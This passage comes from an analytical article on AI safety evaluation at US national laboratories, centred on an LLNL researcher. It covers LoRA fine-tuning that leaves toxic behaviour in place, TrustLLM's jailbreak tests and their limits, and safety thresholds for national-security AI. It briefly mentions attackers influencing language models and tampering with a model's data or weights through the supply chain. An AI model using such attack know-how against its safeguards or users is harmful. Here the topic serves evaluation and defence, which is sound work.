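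The saving comes with a restriction, because a low-rank correction can change the table in only a few independent ways. B also starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original, and training has to remove any bad behavior it inherits. Das and colleagues suspected that at low ranks, training would not remove enough of it.

To test this, they collected toxic or stereotyped completions from Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B, had another model write harmless alternatives, and fine-tuned the two models on those. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful completions, while LoRA left most of them in place at low ranks and removed more at higher ranks. For the prompt "She should work as a", OPT fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 2 predicted the same words as the original model, with nearly the same confidence. The lower the rank, the closer Llama-2's next-word probabilities stayed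 to those of the original model.

A second experiment tested whether LoRA widens the accuracy gap between well-represented and under-represented groups of examples. The models classified film reviews (IMDb) and short statements (SST2) as positive or negative. The table gives the gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points, for the data mix the team labelled 25/75.

| Model and data | LoRA, rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
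|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IMDb | 7.8 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2, SST2 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| OPT 1.3B, IMDb | 7.2 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| OPT 1.3B, SST2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Das and colleagues saw a clear pattern here, but it is clear only for GPT-2, the oldest of their models. The differences for OPT are small, and its IMDb figures are identical in the team's other data mix, which may be a copying error. Most experiments were run only once, so the results can't show how much of a small difference is due to chance.

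Another possible explanation for the toxicity result is that some of the LoRA models were undertrained. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, meaning that each training step should move the weights further. The appendix gives one rate for those experiments, so both methods may have used it. If undertraining is the cause, the result would still be a useful warning to practitioners, but they could fix the problem without giving up LoRA.

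In the same month, a Stanford team (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) published a contrary result in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on tasks that included detecting hate speech, classifying faces and translating text. They found no consistent pattern of LoRA being less fair, and the rank made little difference. Their evidence on accuracy gaps is stronger than the other paper's, because they repeated their main classification experiments five times and compared the methods where LoRA matched full fine-tuning in overall performance. In one case where LoRA did look less fair, the disadvantage disappeared when they switched to a better base model, which fits the other paper's contrast between GPT-2 and OPT.

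But Ding and colleagues deliberately avoided tasks that teach a model to be fair, reasoning that the results would not carry over to other tasks. Removing toxic behaviour is one of those tasks, so their study does not address the more worrying half of the case against LoRA. "Inherently unfair" is too strong for the evidence in the 2024 version. A safer conclusion is that a low-compute correction such as LoRA may fail to remove the behaviour it targets, and that developers should check before relying on it.

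Kailkhura's own comment is closer to this than to the title. He called on AI researchers to "reflect deeply on the unintended consequences" of fine-tuning methods and hoped the work would lead to careful evaluation of them, but he didn't say that anyone should stop using LoRA.

### Could proofs replace these tests?

All three papers rely on testing, which Kailkhura had said in 2023 could give a false sense of security. This objection applies to TrustLLM, whose jailbreak prompts use 13 fixed methods. The team left out many attacks that search for a successful prompt by optimization, partly because some of them need access to a model's internals. A real attacker would not be limited to these 13 methods, so GPT-4's 91% refusal rate shows only how it responds to them. Early defences against adversarial images similarly looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them.

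Formal verification is hard to extend to large language models. The language proofs in Kailkhura's talk covered only synonym swaps in small networks with two possible answers. A chatbot can give many equally acceptable replies, so a change in its answer is not necessarily a fault. To prove that it never reveals private information, someone would first have to define mathematically which sentences reveal it. Larger models are also harder to verify because the bounds from linear relaxation tend to loosen as they pass through more layers.

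Proofs can still help where a model's output has an exact meaning. When Claude wrote its proofs about open-source software, a computer could check each one, so people could trust the result without trusting Claude. The same approach would work for a program or mathematical argument that a model produced for a laboratory, but not for a summary of an experiment or advice on what to try next. For those, the only available evidence is still the kind TrustLLM collects.

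## What part does he see for national laboratories in AI safety and evaluation?

Kailkhura has said little about whether national laboratories should design and run tests of language models. He came closest in the November 2023 newsletter, when he thanked IEEE for his senior membership. He described LLNL as committed to "pioneering research that ensures the development of dependable AI", in line with President Biden's executive order, but did not propose a programme.

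The order gave the DOE more to do than his remark suggests. It told the department to build tools for testing whether AI models could produce outputs that amount to nuclear, biological or other threats, and to "develop model guardrails that reduce such risks". Rick Stevens (2024) of Argonne National Laboratory quoted the second instruction in *FASST Initiative*, a set of slides on the DOE's plans for AI. At Livermore, staff from two AI institutes worked with the laboratory's leaders to send the DOE research results and safety strategies, as LLNL reported in the same newsletter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so Kailkhura's remark ties the laboratory's work to a policy no longer in force. He has made no recorded comment on the change.

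According to his LLNL staff profile, Kailkhura works closely with specialists in materials science, energetics (the study of explosives and propellants) and biology, and his team is building methods for "evaluating, stress-testing, and aligning AI models". The laboratory's description, which isn't in his own words, includes no results or model names. The collaboration makes sense because a machine learning researcher can measure how often a model changes its answer, but it takes a chemist to recognize that a suggested mixture would explode. The stated aim is to fit models to the laboratory's own scientific and security objectives, which is a narrower job than checking the AI industry's products for the public.

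### The 2024 workshop

In spring 2024, the University of California and LLNL held a one-day workshop on AI safety in Livermore. According to LLNL's May 2 summary, dozens of AI researchers from the DOE laboratories, universities and industry came to align their strategies for safe AI. The workshop included keynote speeches and panels of researchers and policymakers.

The *News and Events* page of UCLCC, the centre that hosted the workshop, has a photograph of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell with six of the laboratory's staff. Among the six were Brian Giera, who directed the Data Science Institute, and Pat Falcone, the laboratory's deputy director for science and technology. The caption describes the group as "attendees, speakers and organizers" but doesn't identify each person's role.

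Neither the summary nor the caption mentions Kailkhura or any joint agreement, so the workshop is evidence about his employer rather than him. It is still relevant because his laboratory was evidently willing to host Bengio and Russell, who are among the best-known researchers to warn that advanced AI could pursue aims its makers never intended. Kailkhura's division of risks does not include that worry.

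### The laboratory's own case

LLNL makes a fuller argument than Kailkhura does, starting with the high-regret applications described on its research page. According to a National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) report, which Stevens also quoted, nuclear security work may have little data to learn from, and limits on a model's accuracy there are "likely to be much tighter than in industry or academia". A weapons laboratory also can't release a product and learn from its failures as a company can. This is a good reason to doubt that a commercial model, or a commercial test of one, is adequate for the laboratory's work, but it doesn't show that the laboratory would be better than anyone else at testing models for other uses.

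The argument based on the laboratories' equipment is stronger. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) reported in March 2025 that its supercomputer El Capitan is 16 times as powerful as its predecessor and can run both precise physical simulations and AI. LLNL also operates the National Ignition Facility, where a fusion experiment in December 2022 released 3.15 megajoules of energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Scientists can use such facilities to check a model's prediction against a simulation or a physical result, so they don't have to rely on a benchmark's answer key.

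Two current projects show how this can work. In one, a camera and an AI system measure 3D-printed parts layer by layer, and LLNL has demonstrated the system on a part too big for an ordinary CT scanner. An engineer could check the system's accuracy by having it measure an object of known size. In the other, called Aires Tide, LLNL contributes AI methods for optimizing the payload of flight test vehicles, and its partners include experts in manufacturing and flight testing. A design that performs well only in the model's predictions should fail in a flight test. These checks are much more direct than asking a chatbot to recognize stereotypes, but they cover only questions that an experiment can answer.

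Kailkhura has made points similar to parts of this case. He has called AI safety research critical because of the laboratory's national security applications, complained that expert labels are expensive, and asked for guarantees instead of good test scores. But he does not argue in any of his quoted remarks that LLNL's computers or experiments qualify it to judge other people's models.

### What the laboratories do now

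The DOE laboratories now do some of that judging. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal body for testing advanced models, set up a task force with the DOE, ten of its laboratories and several other agencies to study national security risks, including nuclear and biological ones. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

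Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has a centre for AI security research, CAISER. The laboratory's *AI researchers are challenging science behind securing AI systems* describes a summit where CAISER members showed 40 researchers and guests how an attacker might influence a language model without access to its algorithm. They also discussed files that combine two file types and can slip into a system that expects only one. This work is close to Kailkhura's own research on attackers, but there is no record of his involvement.

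Much of the other activity tests whether AI is useful, not whether it is dangerous. At the 2025 session, teams drawn from more than 1,400 DOE scientists tried advanced models on data analysis and problem-solving. The organizers planned further work with AI companies on tools for forming hypotheses, automating experiments and writing code. At a later summer clinic, nearly 100 students, mentors and staff from LLNL practised scientific and technical work with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. A scientist who spends a day using a model for help may notice some of its weaknesses, but is unlikely to find the failures that a determined attacker would.

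The largest programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It combines AI with the laboratories' supercomputers, experiments and data to speed up discovery. LLNL leads ten of its first-phase projects and contributes to 19 more. The laboratory lists fusion, materials, biology and quantum technology among the subjects of its ten, but not AI safety. Some of LLNL's other AI work has built-in safeguards. In one project, agents build and troubleshoot scientific software while human experts guide them and check the results. The laboratory's director, Kim Budil, says it wants to deploy its tools "responsibly, securely and for meaningful mission impact", but the laboratory's overview of its AI work does not include a standard that a system must meet before deployment.

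### Can a laboratory judge a technology it promotes?

The obvious objection to these laboratories as evaluators is that they want AI to succeed. When LLNL founded its AI Innovation Incubator in 2021, it signed memoranda of understanding with Google, IBM and Nvidia. OpenAI's page for a June 2026 event lists Brian Spears, the incubator's director, as a speaker. Sandia Lab News (2026) reports that Chrisma Jackson, a director in nuclear deterrence at Sandia, another nuclear weapons laboratory, told colleagues who might be reluctant to use AI that "Not taking a risk is a risk". An evaluator who hears this from senior managers has a reason to judge a model good enough.

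*Project Genesis at LLNL*, by Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group near the laboratory, raises a different conflict. Nuclear weapons activities account for about 89% of LLNL's requested budget for 2027, and the group infers that most of its AI work must also concern nuclear weapons. The inference is weak, because AI work may not be spread evenly across the budget, and most of the subjects on LLNL's Genesis list are civilian. But the figure does show that most of the laboratory's funding is for nuclear weapons work. The group also points out that the Genesis order presents the mission as a race for technological dominance, and people in a race have less time for testing.

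LLNL does not depend on selling language models, and it suffers the consequences if one fails in its own work, so it has a stronger interest in an accurate test than a company that wants to advertise a high score. Outsiders would also struggle to replace it. An evaluator must know what is true and secret to judge whether a chatbot has revealed something useful about a nuclear weapon, and few people outside the weapons laboratories do.

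The laboratories also have experience reviewing their own work. One speaker at the OpenAI event had spent seven years on a "Director's Red Team" at LLNL, a group that challenges the laboratory's annual assessment of the nuclear stockpile, and four years chairing its counterpart at Los Alamos. A similar team could review AI systems, as long as its members did not work on the projects they reviewed. It would still report to the director, so it would not be independent of the laboratory.

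Kailkhura's publications are modest evidence that a laboratory employee can report unwelcome results. He co-wrote papers that found faults in leading language models and in a popular way of fine-tuning them, but those models and methods were developed elsewhere. He and his co-authors also published the low accuracy of their own certified image classifiers, which is stronger evidence. A harder test would be whether an employee could report a bad result for a system that LLNL had already decided to deploy.

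### How safe is safe enough?

Even an honest evaluator needs to know what result counts as a pass. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that nobody has settled this for AI. Engineers in nuclear power and other dangerous fields start with a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, with a far stricter design target. According to Khlaaf and West, AI developers have replaced such limits with looser ones of their own, using an arms race with China as the excuse.

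They also accuse developers of using the terms of safety engineering without the substance. A "safety case", for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The threshold for "safe enough" has to be set before the argument is made. In their reading, Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using the safety case to produce the threshold.

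The Safety Integrity Level, an example from the paper, shows how demanding older thresholds can be. This scale rates a protective system by how often it may fail when needed. The last column of the table adds a rough calculation. If *n* independent, representative tests produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Level | Permitted failure rate | Failure-free tests needed to show the level |
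|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

The best classifier from Kailkhura's 2024 study of adversarial training still failed on about 26% of attacked images, too many for even the lowest level. TrustLLM's 1,300 jailbreak prompts are not representative of real attacks. Even if they were, and a model refused every one, they could support level 2 at most. The comparison is rough because the scale applies to a whole protective system, not one component. If a classifier failed 10% of the time and its backup failed 1% of the time, both would fail together only 0.1% of the time if their failures were independent. They might not be, because an attacker might look for inputs that defeat both.

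Khlaaf and West also object to general tests. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for a generic vehicle. By the same reasoning, a benchmark such as TrustLLM can't show that a model is fit for weapons work. The methods in Kailkhura's profile are closer to what Khlaaf and West want, since his team works with specialists on specific problems. Khlaaf and West even say that AI "red-teaming", or probing a model for harmful outputs, should have been stress-testing, which is an established technique. They would be less happy with the profile's talk of aligning models, because they think alignment confuses a system's purpose with the harm it may cause. That complaint goes too far, since they accept that a system's intended purpose can itself be a hazard, which makes work on its aims part of safety by their own definition.

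Their warning about supply chains fits Kailkhura's research better. When a military system uses a commercial model, anyone who can tamper with that model's data or weights may also compromise the military system. A laboratory can guard its own training data against an attack like his from 2021, but has much less control over a model it gets from a company.

Defenders of faster adoption can answer that caution has risks too. Tina Nenoff, who leads Sandia's AI strategy, told the same meeting as Jackson that the United States was approaching "two peer adversaries" and had to work differently. Starr also weighed risks against benefits, so the harm from delay should be counted. But "not taking a risk is a risk" helps in deciding which risks to take only if someone estimates the risks of both acting and waiting. Khlaaf and West treat many claims about AI's abilities as unsubstantiated. AI has advanced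 a great deal since they wrote, but more capable models need a threshold just as much.

Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and society should decide which to accept. On that view, Kailkhura is right not to announce a pass mark for AI in national security, and LLNL's proper role is to give accurate measurements to the people who choose one. The laboratory has moved in this direction, with three of its researchers co-writing an AI primer for California lawmakers. The Livermore Lab Foundation, which helped to release the primer, says its central theme is closer collaboration between technical experts and policymakers. Another partner was an affiliate of the state's chamber of commerce, and the foundation's summary favours safeguards that do not constrain "responsible innovation", so the advice was not free of business interests.

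This division of labour is hard to maintain in nuclear weapons work. Khlaaf and West point out that companies keep the details of their models secret, while governments classify how they use those models. Legislators with the right clearances could still set a threshold and see the test results, but the public would have to take the legislators' word that a system had met it.
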